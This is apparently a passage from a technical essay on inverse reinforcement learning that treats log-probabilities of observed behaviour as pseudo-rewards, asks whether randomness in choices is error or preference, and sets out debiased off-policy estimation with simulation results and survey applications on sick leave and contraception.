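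Even so, the signal contains some useful information. Li and colleagues changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay. The reward dropped at the altered digit and stayed much the same at most other tokens. Further training on this reward, with no data beyond the original examples, improved four models on four tests of instruction-following.

A related proposal uses a model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that, if the training text comes from near-optimal experts, these logits act as the long-run values $Q$ for a particular inverse reinforcement learning problem. Subtracting the soft value of the next state from each logit gives what the survey calls the endogenous reward.

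The endogenous reward and the log-probability differ only by a shaping term. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the prediction task does not determine that number, which corresponds to the unknown soft value. Over a whole response, the shaping terms sum to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Both rewards therefore rank the responses to a given prompt identically and by the same margins. Comparisons between responses to different prompts can depend on which reward is used, and the model's predictions provide no basis for choosing between the two.

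## Whether randomness in behaviour counts as error or as preference

Removing an option from the agent in the two-state example raised its policy value but lowered its soft value, which includes the extra payoff from entropy or shocks. The theorem about value differences concerns policy values, so anyone who uses it to judge what is good for the agent is choosing to exclude that extra payoff.

Whether a measure of the agent's welfare should include the extra payoff depends on why the agent's choices vary. Suppose a commuter takes the train on 60% of mornings, the bus on 30% and a bicycle on 10%, and nothing in the record distinguishes one morning from another. If the commuter cycles by mistake, when half asleep, the extra payoff serves only to make the model fit, and the latent reward alone is the right measure. But if the commuter cycles on sunny mornings, when the ride is better than the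 train, the extra payoff includes the pleasure of those rides, and the measure should include it too.

### What changes when the extra payoff counts

Write $W(\pi)$ for the *inclusive value* of a policy, which adds the entropy bonus to the reward:

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left\{r^\dagger(s_t,a_t) - \tau\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right\}\right].$$

Averaging $-\log\pi$ over the policy's own actions gives its entropy, so the second term is the bonus. At temperature $\tau$, the identity behind the pseudo-reward becomes $\tau\log\pi_0 = r^\dagger + \gamma PV^\dagger - V^\dagger$. If we use it to replace $r^\dagger$, the soft values telescope as before and leave

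$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[V^\dagger(S_0)] - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}\right].$$

In each state, the average of that log-ratio is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$,

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. (To see why, note that $\log z$ is at most $z-1$, so $-D(s)$ is at most $\sum_a \{\pi_0(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\}$, which is zero.) It is infinite if $\pi$ takes an action that the agent never takes.

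For the behaviour policy itself the divergence is zero everywhere, so $W(\pi_0)$ is the expected soft value of the starting state. Hence

$$W(\pi) - W(\pi_0) = -\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(s_t)\right].$$

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves this identity under the name "soft sub-optimality lemma". Its version averages the divergence over the states that the policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily, and divides by $1-\gamma$. The paper uses the lemma to measure the shortfall of a partly trained policy when the reward is known and an algorithm is gradually learning the soft-optimal policy. Here, the observer already has the soft-optimal policy but doesn't know the reward.

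The right-hand side is never positive, so no policy can beat the observed one. This follows from the model's assumption that the agent maximises $W$, and the identity adds only the size of the loss from doing anything else. If inclusive value is the right standard, the hospital's guideline cannot improve on the physician's observed behaviour, whatever the records contain. The records can still show how much the physician would lose under the guideline, and which of two guidelines would cause the smaller loss.

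In the two-state example, with the soft value of $x$ set to 4 as before, four policies that start in $x$ compare as follows.

| Policy | Reward | Entropy bonus | Inclusive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | 2.954 | 1.046 | 4.000 |
| Stay 90% of the time in $x$, as observed in $y$ | 3.235 | 0.696 | 3.931 |
| Always stay | 3.554 | 0 | 3.554 |
| Always move | 1.392 | 0 | 1.392 |

The always-stay policy scores 0.600 higher than the observed behaviour on reward alone, but 0.446 lower once the bonus is included. The same loss follows from the divergence. Because the agent stays 80% of the time, always staying has a divergence of $\log(1/0.8) = 0.223$ at every step, and with a discount factor of 0.5 the steps add up to twice that, or 0.446.

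The policy in the second row, which makes the agent slightly more likely to stay, achieves almost half of the available gain in reward and lowers inclusive value by only 0.069. Close to the observed behaviour, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change in policy, while the divergence grows with the square of that size. A small change in the direction that the reward comparison favours is therefore fairly safe whether the randomness is error or preference.

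Always-stay and always-move have no entropy, so the margin between them is 2.162 whether or not the bonus counts. The dispute affects only comparisons between policies that differ in how random they are. That includes any comparison between a fixed rule and the observed behaviour, because a soft-optimal agent always randomises to some degree.

### Who carries out the new policy

An agent that likes variety gets the entropy bonus from randomness, whatever produces it. For an agent with private information, the entropy of a policy is the highest average shock that someone could receive by choosing with the policy's frequencies while seeing the shocks. Someone who can't see them receives zero on average. If a program replaces the agent and follows $\pi_0$ exactly, it stays at random 80% of the time in $x$ and 50% of the time in $y$. If the agent was acting on private information, the program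 earns 2.954 where the agent earned 4.000, because the program can't see the shocks.

The pseudo-reward gives this loss directly. A policy's value under $\log\pi_0$ equals its value under the latent reward minus the expected soft value of the starting state, which is what the agent itself obtains, shocks included. So if the noise is private information, the figures of −0.446 for always-stay, −2.608 for always-move and −1.046 for the copying program measure the value lost by handing the decision to someone who can't see the shocks. Each figure is then meaningful on its own, as well as in comparison with the others.

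### Taking away the bicycle

The commuter's choice has no future steps, so the calculation is simple. The pseudo-rewards of train, bus and bicycle are −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303, and their average at the observed frequencies is −0.898. Without the bicycle, the commuter splits the mornings two to one between train and bus, which gives an average of −0.742 and raises the mean latent reward by 0.156.

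The inclusive value was zero, the logarithm of probabilities that sum to 1. Without the bicycle it is $\log(0.6+0.3) = \log 0.9$, or −0.105.

Losing the bicycle affects only the one in ten mornings on which the commuter would have cycled. On those mornings, it leaves the commuter better off by an average of 1.56 if cycling is a blunder, but worse off by an average of 1.05 if the commuter had a reason to cycle.

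An evaluator who is unsure could count some share $w$ of the extra payoff. Removing the bicycle lowers the entropy by 0.261, so the change in value is $0.156 - 0.261w$, which turns negative once $w$ passes about 60%. When always-stay is compared with the observed behaviour in the two-state example, the threshold is about 57%. This method is crude, because error and preference may not combine linearly, but it shows how much of the randomness would have to reflect preference to reverse the comparison.

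### The case for counting it

Economists usually count the randomness as preference. Rosen and Small (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, extended the tools for measuring consumer welfare to choices between separate options, such as whether to drive or take the train. When the shocks are Gumbel, this measure is the *log-sum*, the soft value of a single choice. Dividing it by the utility of an extra dollar to the consumer converts it to money. According to Karlstrom (2012), using the difference in log-sums before and after a change to forecast the welfare effects of transport policy is becoming standard practice.

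That article also discusses the problem that a person's unrecorded tastes probably stay much the same after a new road opens, whereas the simplest reading of the formula has them redrawn. The average gain is the same either way, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, but the gains and losses are distributed differently among individuals.

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) likewise measure welfare for decisions over time by the change in a value function that includes the shocks. The best argument for this practice is that people have reasons that the data don't record. A man who sees a doctor on the first day of an illness may have a frightening symptom that no survey recorded. An evaluator who treats his visit as noise will conclude that he would have been better off staying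 at home, and will reach the same conclusion about anyone else whose reasons are missing from the data.

However, the log-sum can rise when the customer gains nothing. Suppose a shop replaces a display of one pen with a hundred identical pens. In the model each pen has its own independent shock, so the customer's log-sum rises by $\log 100$, or 4.6, which is far more than the commuter would lose with the bicycle. Defenders of the shock reading can reply that identical pens should share a shock. That is fair, but without independent shocks, the formula that made the shock model equivalent to soft-optimality no longer holds, and the size of the extra payoff depends heavily on an assumption about shocks nobody observed.

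### The case for leaving it out

Machine learning researchers more often treat the randomness as imperfection. They call a human demonstrator "noisily rational" when the person mostly picks good actions and sometimes slips, and they want to learn the aim behind the demonstrations. A robot learning to pour tea, for example, should not copy the tremor in the demonstrator's hand. Both readings can appear in one paper. Van der Laan and colleagues introduce utility shocks to accommodate suboptimal choices, then explain that an agent with such shocks behaves optimally once the shocks are taken into account.

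When the observed agent is a trained program, the entropy bonus may be only a training aid. Mei and colleagues prove that the bonus speeds up learning, even when the algorithm has exact information about which way to improve. In one simulated problem with five actions, learning without a bonus stayed near a poor policy for about eight million iterations, and a bonus with a temperature of 0.2 made learning much faster. They describe the soft-optimal policy as biased and consider ways to remove the bias, such as switching the bonus off partway through training or gradually lowering the temperature. To designers who work like this, any randomness left at the end is a by-product of training, and the latent reward is what they wanted the program to pursue.

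People's mistakes are a harder case, because some aren't worth the effort of avoiding. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2011), Matejka and McKay derived the softmax formula from a model in which people don't know what their options are worth and finding out takes attention. Suppose an agent chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, which look alike at first, and the effort of learning one unit of information (measured with natural logarithms) is as bad for the agent as losing one unit of reward. The agent then learns just enough to pick the better option 73% of the time, which takes $\log 2 - 0.582 = 0.111$ units of information. The other 27% of its choices are errors, but the effort of avoiding them would outweigh the reward gained. A reliable label on the better option would bring the agent 0.269 in reward and also save it the 0.111 in effort, whereas persuading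 it to be more careful would leave it worse off. So even when randomness is error, the gain in latent reward is a gain to the agent only if the new policy doesn't make the agent work harder for it.

There is a further difficulty with the error reading once choices have later consequences. The soft value that enters the agent's long-run values counts future entropy or future shocks, so a soft-optimal agent looks forward to its own randomness. An agent that regarded its randomness as blundering would have no reason to. Suppose that it plans sensibly instead: it values each action by the reward it expects to collect, knowing that it will blunder later, and then errs by the softmax rule. Let $U(s)$ be the expected reward from its own behaviour, starting in state $s$. Then

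$$\log\pi_0(a \mid s) = r^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,(PU)(s,a) - L(s),$$

where $L(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging both sides over the agent's choices in state $s$ shows that $L(s)$ is $U(s)$ plus the entropy $H(s)$ of those choices. For such an agent, therefore, the function that differs from the reward by a shaping term is $\log\pi_0(a \mid s) + H(s)$, and the plain pseudo-reward is slightly wrong. If the agent in the two-state example were of this kind, always-stay would beat its behaviour by 0.555 instead of 0.600.

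The correction is small here, and it would cancel if the agent were equally random in every state. But someone who uses the theorem to clean up errors is applying it to an agent that plans as if its randomness were valuable, and then judging that agent by a standard that gives the randomness no value. The conflict disappears for a single choice with no future.

### Evidence from outside the record

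The entropy model and the shock model fit any record of choices equally well, so only evidence other than the choices themselves could show where the randomness comes from.

One option is to show a physician the same file twice, some weeks apart and without saying so. Everything about the patient is the same both times, so private information about the patient can't explain a change of mind. Recording more of the circumstances around each choice would also help. If the weather predicts when the commuter cycles, the commuter had a reason for some of the choices that looked random. If a physician's choices vary with the hours left in the shift, the noise looks more like error (or like a reason that the hospital doesn't want to honour). When a physician departs from habit and those patients do better than their charts would predict, the physician probably saw something that the charts left out.

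A cleaner test is to offer the agent a choice of menus. A commuter with good reasons to cycle would give up as much as 0.105 to keep the bicycle, whereas one who knew that cycling was a mistake would give up as much as 0.156 to have someone lock it away. The two readings therefore predict opposite behaviour for people who recognise their mistakes, but people who don't will also give something up to keep the bicycle.

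We can tell a taste for variety from private information by offering the agent a machine that chooses at random with the agent's usual frequencies. In the two-state example, an agent that likes variety for its own sake wouldn't mind the machine, while an agent with private information would give up as much as 1.046 to avoid it.

Response times can help us infer preferences from random choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that inferring preferences from such choices alone requires an assumption about how the noise is distributed. They prove that data on how long people take to choose can replace that assumption if the response times satisfy a simple condition, which standard models in economics and psychology imply. Roughly, people decide faster when one option is clearly better. Response times make the ranking of the options more secure, but they don't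 establish whether the noise around that ranking matters to the person choosing.

### When nobody knows the temperature

All the numbers so far assume a temperature of 1. If the true temperature is some other constant $\tau$, then $\tau\log\pi_0$ differs from the latent reward by a shaping term, and every value difference is $\tau$ times the one the observer computes from $\log\pi_0$. Always-stay then beats the observed behaviour on reward by $0.600\,\tau$, and its inclusive loss is $0.446\,\tau$. Signs, rankings and ratios of differences do not depend on $\tau$, but the size of each difference does, so the observer cannot tell whether 0.600 is a lot.

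A price can fix the scale. If a one-off fee of \$100 on an action lowers the log-odds of choosing it by 0.5, and changes nothing later on, the temperature is \$200 and the advantage of 0.600 is worth \$120. Without something of this kind, an evaluator can't add up gains and losses across people. Suppose a new rule gives one physician a measured gain of 1 and another a measured loss of 0.6. If the second physician's temperature is twice the first's, the true loss is 1.2 on the first physician's scale, and the rule does more harm than good. (Adding the two up also assumes that a unit of reward matters equally to both, which no temperature can establish.)

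Matters get worse if the temperature changes from state to state. A physician may choose more erratically at night than by day, or see more that the chart omits when a patient is very ill. Let the temperature in state $s$ be $\tau(s)$, and let the agent know this when it plans. The softmax rule then gives

$$\tau(s)\log\pi_0(a \mid s) = r^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,(PV^\dagger)(s,a) - V^\dagger(s).$$

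The right-hand side has the same form as before, so the telescoping argument still works, but the correct pseudo-reward is now $\tau(s)\log\pi_0$. An observer who uses $\log\pi_0$ gives some states too much weight and others too little, and can therefore recommend the wrong policy.

The two-state example shows this. An agent starting in $y$ can stay there forever or move to $x$ and stay there. With a temperature of 1 in both states, the values of staying and moving under the pseudo-reward are −1.386 and −0.916, so moving is better. If the temperature in $x$ is 4 instead, the value of staying in $y$ doesn't change, but the penalty for each step in $x$ is four times as large. The value of moving falls to $-0.693 + 0.5 \times 4 \times (-0.446) = -1.586$, so staying is better by 0.199. The ranking reverses once the temperature in $x$ is about 3.1 times that in $y$.

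The agent's choices are the same in both versions, so the observer cannot use them to tell the versions apart. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the model can rationalise any policy that gives every action some probability. This holds whatever temperatures the observer assigns to the states. The inclusive comparison keeps its sign, because a divergence weighted by positive temperatures is still never negative, but its size and its ranking of the alternatives can change. A price would help again if the observer could see its effect in each state separately. If the \$100 fee shifts the log-odds half as much at night as by day, the temperature at night is twice as high.

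## Estimating value differences from data

So far, the observer has known the behaviour policy exactly. An analyst at the hospital has only a finite record of states, actions and next states. In the two-state example, counting how often the agent stays would be enough to estimate the policy. But patients differ in many ways, such as age, blood pressure and history, so hardly any two share a state, and the analyst needs statistical models to generalise across them. Errors in those models cause errors in the estimated value difference.

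### The plug-in method

The simplest approach replaces each unknown in the theorem with an estimate. The analyst first trains a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state. The classifier can be logistic regression, boosted trees or a neural network, as long as it outputs a probability for every action. The small probabilities must also be accurate, so a classifier that always predicts the physician's usual treatment is useless here even if it is right nine times out of ten.

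The analyst then uses the log of the fitted probability, $\log\hat\pi(a \mid s)$, as the missing reward for each recorded state and action. The remaining task is ordinary off-policy evaluation.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* is a common way to do it. It solves the Bellman equation for $q^\pi$ by repeated regression. The analyst starts with $\hat q^{(0)} = 0$. In round $k$, each record $i$ gets a target,

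$$y_i = \log\hat\pi(a_i \mid s_i) + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s_i')\,\hat q^{(k-1)}(s_i',a'),$$

and a regression of these targets on the recorded states and actions gives $\hat q^{(k)}$. The next state $s_i'$ is the one that actually followed. It stands in for a random draw from the transition law, and the regression averages over many such draws, so the analyst never has to model the transition law. The policy $\pi$ enters only through the sum over next actions, which is why the records can come from an agent that behaves differently.

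For the always-stay policy in the two-state example, successive rounds give −0.223, −0.335 and −0.391 as the value of staying in $x$, converging to −0.446. Round $k$ includes the first $k$ rewards, and the remaining error is proportional to $\gamma^k$. With a discount factor of 0.9, it takes 44 rounds for the error to fall below 1% of the final value.

The last step is to average $\hat q$ over the policy's actions and the recorded starting states, do the same for the other policy, and subtract. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses the same two parts, a classifier followed by Q-evaluation, to recover rewards. Both are available off the shelf.

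### When repeated regression goes wrong

Each round's targets come from the previous round's estimate, so errors can compound. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both states have value zero. The analyst fits a one-parameter model in which state 1 has value $w$ and state 2 has value $2w$. This model gives the correct values exactly when $w = 0$.

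Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, nine-tenths of the records start in state 1, and the current estimate is $w = 1$. The target is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ in both states. Least squares weights state 1 more heavily because most records start there, and it sets $w$ to 1.52. The next round gives 2.32, and the estimates grow without limit.

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace this instability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring error. Regression keeps the average error small over the records, while the Bellman update shrinks the average error over the states that the evaluated policy visits, which may be quite different. Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming *Bellman completeness*, which means that if the model can represent a function, it can also represent the targets that the update produces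 from it. The example violates this assumption because no $w$ gives 1.8 in both states. The assumption is awkward because making the model richer can break it.

Their repair changes only the weights in the regression. Each record counts in proportion to how often the evaluated policy would visit its state and action, divided by how often that pair appears in the records. In the example, the policy soon reaches state 2 and stays there. If visits are discounted at $\gamma = 0.9$, state 2 gets 91% of the weight, and each round multiplies the error by 0.92 instead of 1.52. They prove that, for any closed convex class of models and ignoring sampling error, each round with such weights multiplies the error by at most $\sqrt\gamma$.

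### Occupancy ratios

These weights are *occupancy ratios*. For a policy $\pi$, take the expected discounted number of times that it would choose action $a$ in state $s$, and divide by the share of records that contain this pair. The ratio splits into a part for the state and a part for the action,

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \rho^\pi(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

where $\rho^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ divided by that state's share of the records.

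A second way to estimate the policy value is to multiply each recorded pseudo-reward by its occupancy ratio and average the results. In a long record of the two-state agent, $x$ accounts for 5/7 of the steps. Always-stay makes $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots = 2$ discounted visits to $x$, so $\rho^\pi(x) = 2/(5/7) = 2.8$ and the ratio for staying there is $2.8/0.8 = 3.5$. Staying in $x$ makes up 4/7 of the record, so the average is $4/7 \times 3.5 \times (-0.223) = -0.446$, as before.

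With many states, the analyst has to estimate the ratio from a balance condition. The discounted visits to a state and action must equal those at the start plus $\gamma$ times those that flow in from the step before. Older methods search for weights that satisfy this balance for a whole family of test functions, which must be rich enough for the methods to work. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, use repeated fitting instead. They begin with arbitrary weights on the records, move the weighted records one step forward under the new policy, mix in the starting states, fit the ratio that matches the result, and repeat. Each exact round reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ratio to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. The main modelling requirement is that the chosen function class can represent the true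 ratio.

### Why plugging in is biased

The plug-in estimate can be badly off even if every regression converges, because flexible learners smooth their estimates to keep them stable. Smoothing pulls rare, extreme values toward their neighbours, and the resulting errors tend to have the same sign across whole regions of the state space. Averaging over more starting states does not remove them.

Bias from flexible learners matters most for confidence intervals. The width of an interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of independent trajectories, but the learners' errors usually shrink more slowly. With enough data, the bias can therefore exceed the width, leaving a narrow interval around the wrong value.

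Van der Laan and colleagues remove the leading part of the bias by adding two corrections. Write $\hat V(s)$ for the average of $\hat q(s,a)$ over the evaluated policy's actions, and $P_n$ for an average over all recorded steps. Their estimate of the policy's value under the pseudo-reward is

$$\begin{aligned}\hat\psi = {}& \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat V(S_{i,0}) \\ &+ P_n\left[\hat\rho(S)\,\frac{\pi(A \mid S)}{\hat\pi(A \mid S)}\left\{\log\hat\pi(A \mid S)+\gamma\hat V(S')-\hat q(S,A)\right\}\right] \\ &+ P_n\left[\hat\rho(S)\left\{\frac{\pi(A \mid S)}{\hat\pi(A \mid S)}-1\right\}\right].\end{aligned}$$

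The first line is the plug-in estimate.

### Correcting the value function

The braces in the second line contain the *temporal-difference error*, which is the pseudo-reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value $\hat q$ assigned to the action. If $\hat q$ is correct, these errors average to zero at every state and action. If they are positive on average for some kind of patient, $\hat q$ is too low for those patients. The effect on the policy value depends on how often the policy would meet such patients, so the formula weights each error by the occupancy ratio.

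This correction comes from the standard setting, where rewards are recorded. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, combined an estimated value function with an estimated occupancy ratio in this way. Their estimator is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the right value even if one of the two estimates is wrong.

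When rewards are latent, the second line can't detect an error in the pseudo-reward. If the classifier overstates the probability of a rare treatment, the pseudo-reward for that treatment is too high, and so is the $\hat q$ that fitted Q-evaluation produces. The temporal-difference errors compare $\hat q$ with the same faulty pseudo-reward, so they average to zero, as they would if the pseudo-reward were correct.

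### Correcting the estimated reward

The third line compensates for having estimated the reward. If the classifier is exactly right, the ratio $\pi/\hat\pi$ averages to 1 over the agent's actions in any state, because

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = \sum_a\pi(a \mid s) = 1,$$

and the third line averages to zero. If the classifier is wrong, let $\delta(s,a) = \log\hat\pi(a \mid s)-\log\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be its error in the pseudo-reward. The average in a state then becomes

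$$\sum_a\pi_0(a \mid s)\left\{\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}-1\right\} = \sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\left\{e^{-\delta(s,a)}-1\right\} \approx -\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\,\delta(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the error that the evaluated policy would accumulate in that state. Multiplying by $\hat\rho(s)$ weights it by the discounted number of visits, so the third line cancels the classifier's error up to terms of order $\delta^2$.

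Take a single decision in which the agent picks an action 2% of the time, the classifier puts it at 2.5%, and the evaluated policy always picks it. The true pseudo-reward is $\log 0.02 = -3.912$ and the plug-in estimate is $\log 0.025 = -3.689$, which is too high by 0.223. In the records, $\pi/\hat\pi$ is 40 for the 2% of cases with this action and 0 for the rest. It averages 0.8, so the correction is −0.2 and the error falls to 0.023. (The correction works because the records still contain the true frequency, whatever the classifier made of it.)

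### When the policy is also an estimate

If the hospital withdraws a treatment, the physician adapts, and the analyst has to compute the new policy from $\log\hat\pi$ before evaluating it. An error in the classifier then affects both the computed policy and its estimated value.

Such a shift affects the policy value because a soft-optimal agent maximises reward plus the extra payoff from entropy or shocks, while the policy value counts only reward. If the agent maximised the policy value itself, a small shift would hardly matter, since a function is flat at its maximum. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore add further corrections based on a *signed* occupancy ratio. This is the ordinary ratio multiplied by how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state, with the resulting positive and negative amounts carried forward through later steps.

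Current practice is the special case in which nothing is withdrawn. Its value also depends on an estimated policy, so comparing the guideline with current practice requires these corrections on one side. To get a standard error for the difference in value, the analyst subtracts one policy's contribution from the other's for each trajectory and measures the spread of these differences.

### What the confidence interval guarantees

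The corrections only work on records that the learners weren't trained on, because a flexible learner partly memorises its training data and leaves residuals that are too small. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore use *cross-fitting*. They divide the trajectories into groups, train on all but one, compute the corrections on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once.

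They then need the estimates to improve fast enough. Since the corrections leave squares and products of errors, the individual errors can shrink fairly slowly. The error in the log-probabilities enters as a square, so it must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The remaining condition concerns a product,

$$\left(\lVert\hat\rho-\rho^\pi\rVert+\lVert\log\hat\pi-\log\pi_0\rVert\right)\times\lVert\mathcal{T}(\hat q-q^\pi)\rVert,$$

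which must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The bars denote a root-mean-square error over the records. The last factor measures how far $\hat q$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation with the true pseudo-reward. A slow estimate of the occupancy ratio is acceptable if $\hat q$ improves quickly enough to compensate.

With 10,000 trajectories, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Errors of 0.05 in each factor would multiply to 0.0025, which is small by comparison, while an uncorrected estimate could be off by about 0.05. If $\hat\pi$ is right, the estimate converges as long as either $\hat q$ or $\hat\rho$ does. But if the classifier converges to the wrong probabilities, neither $\hat q$ nor $\hat\rho$ can correct the resulting error. This problem doesn't arise when rewards are recorded.

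Under these conditions and some bounds on the estimates, $\hat\psi$ is approximately normal around the true value in large samples, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side contains the true value about 95% of the time. The estimator is also *efficient*, meaning that no other regular estimator that makes equally weak assumptions about the reward and the transition law has a smaller variance in large samples. The interval accounts for chance in which trajectories the analyst saw, but not for the possibility that the physician isn't soft-optimal or that the analyst picked the wrong discount factor.

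### Rarely chosen actions

These estimates require coverage, and the logarithm makes the requirement strict because errors in $\log p$ grow as the action probability $p$ shrinks. Suppose the analyst observes $m$ decisions in one state and estimates $p$ by the action's frequency. The standard error of the estimated $\log p$ is roughly $\sqrt{(1-p)/(mp)}$. With 500 decisions, it is 0.045 for an action taken half the time, 0.31 for one taken 2% of the time, and about 1 for one taken 0.2% of the time. There is also a 37% chance that the 0.2% action never occurs in the data, which makes the estimate minus infinity.

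A classifier avoids infinite estimates by generalising from similar states, but the estimates then depend on how it generalises. A few hundred decisions usually can't distinguish an action probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001, yet the natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2.3. If a policy takes such an action at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted differences add up to 23.

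Nearly deterministic behaviour is the hard case for this reason. If a physician almost never departs from the usual treatment, the records contain hardly any exceptions to use in estimating the small probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the error in recovered rewards. If every choice probability is at least $\underline p$, the part of the bound due to the classifier grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\underline p}$. When the probability of the rarest action falls to a quarter of its value, this part doubles, and bringing it back down takes about four times as much data.

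The reliability of the estimate depends on how far the policy under evaluation departs from the observed behaviour. Evaluating a guideline that keeps to the physician's usual treatments requires the logarithms of large probabilities, which can be estimated well from the records. If a guideline instead prescribes for every patient a treatment that the physician gives to one in 50, each record of that treatment gets a weight of 50, so a few unusual patients can determine the result. A new policy may also lead to states that the agent's own behaviour seldom produced, where the analyst has little evidence about the agent's choices or their consequences.

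The usual remedy is *clipping*, which raises any fitted probability below a chosen floor to that floor. This keeps the logarithms and weights within bounds but biases the pseudo-rewards of rare actions upward. If an action's true probability is 0.5% and the floor is 2%, its pseudo-reward rises from −5.3 to −3.9, and every policy that uses the action looks better than it should. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation with several floors to check whether the result comes from the choice of floor rather than from the records.

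When some state-action pairs never appear in the records, van der Laan and Kallus propose counting a policy's rewards only until it reaches the first such pair. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. The pseudo-reward is never positive, so here the truncated total is an upper bound. If a guideline's upper bound lies below the value of current practice, the guideline is worse, whatever happens in the unrecorded situations.

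### A simulation with a known answer

Van der Laan and colleagues tested their estimator in an artificial environment with two continuous state variables and four actions. The state follows nonlinear rules with random noise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The two tasks were to value a fixed policy and to value an agent that re-optimises after losing its rarest action, with its temperature lowered to 0.6. They ran each task 300 times with 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 independent transitions.

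| Task | Transitions | Plug-in bias | Debiased bias | Plug-in typical error | Debiased typical error | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Re-optimising agent | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90.0% |
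| Re-optimising agent | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 0.093 | 0.047 | 91.3% |
| Re-optimising agent | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

(The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random variation. The last column is for the debiased intervals, which should contain the truth 95% of the time.)

For the fixed policy, the plug-in bias grows with the sample size. This is probably because the experiments used quadratic value functions and no quadratic fits the true one, so more data brings the estimate closer to the wrong function. At 10,000 transitions, the plug-in bias is 1.7 times the standard deviation of the estimate. An interval of the usual width around the estimate would contain the true value about 60% of the time for the fixed policy and about 40% of the time for the re-optimising agent.

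The corrections barely increase the random variation. For the fixed policy at 10,000 transitions, the standard deviation is 0.048 without them and 0.049 with them. They help less in small samples. At 2,500 transitions, the typical error for the fixed policy barely improves, and some of the intervals at the two smaller sample sizes are too narrow. With 300 runs, the percentages in the last column vary by a point or two by chance, so 97.0% and 94.3% are both compatible with 95%.

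The test was easy in two respects. The classifier had the correct form, a logistic model with the same terms as the true behaviour policy, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a badly chosen classifier would perform. The agent also takes every action at least about 4% of the time in every state, so the clipping floors, 0.1% for the fixed policy and 2% for the re-optimising agent, can rarely have made a difference. The experiments did not test nearly deterministic behaviour, where the theory predicts problems.

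### Illness episodes and contraception

The two applications to survey data, on sick leave and on contraception, use the version for re-optimising agents. In the sick-leave application, the state includes the day of the illness, the type of diagnosis, earlier visits and absences, income, sick-leave entitlement, insurance and general health. An episode ends with recovery, after which the reward is zero.

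Van der Laan and colleagues had to rebuild the sample from public files. They got 731 episodes, compared with Gilleskie's 726, and 41.6% of them included a physician visit, compared with 43.9% in the original. Where a survey recorded only the number of working days missed within a period, they assigned the exact dates by a fixed rule.

The contraception data come from the linked 1970 and 1975 National Fertility Surveys and cover 2,104 couples for a total of 10,441 couple-years. The couples used no contraception in 1,848 of those years and temporary contraception in 7,821, and chose sterilisation in 772.

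The table shows how removing early physician visits or sterilisation changes the policy value, with 95% intervals, and the discounted number of visits or births.

| Discount factor | Value, no early visits | Visits | Value, no sterilisation | Births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.213 (0.186 to 0.241) | −0.121 | 0.132 (0.116 to 0.147) | −0.007 |
| 0.50 | 0.309 (0.281 to 0.337) | −0.180 | 0.224 (0.189 to 0.259) | −0.010 |
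| 0.90 | 0.383 (0.310 to 0.455) | −0.225 | 0.352 (0.307 to 0.396) | −0.006 |
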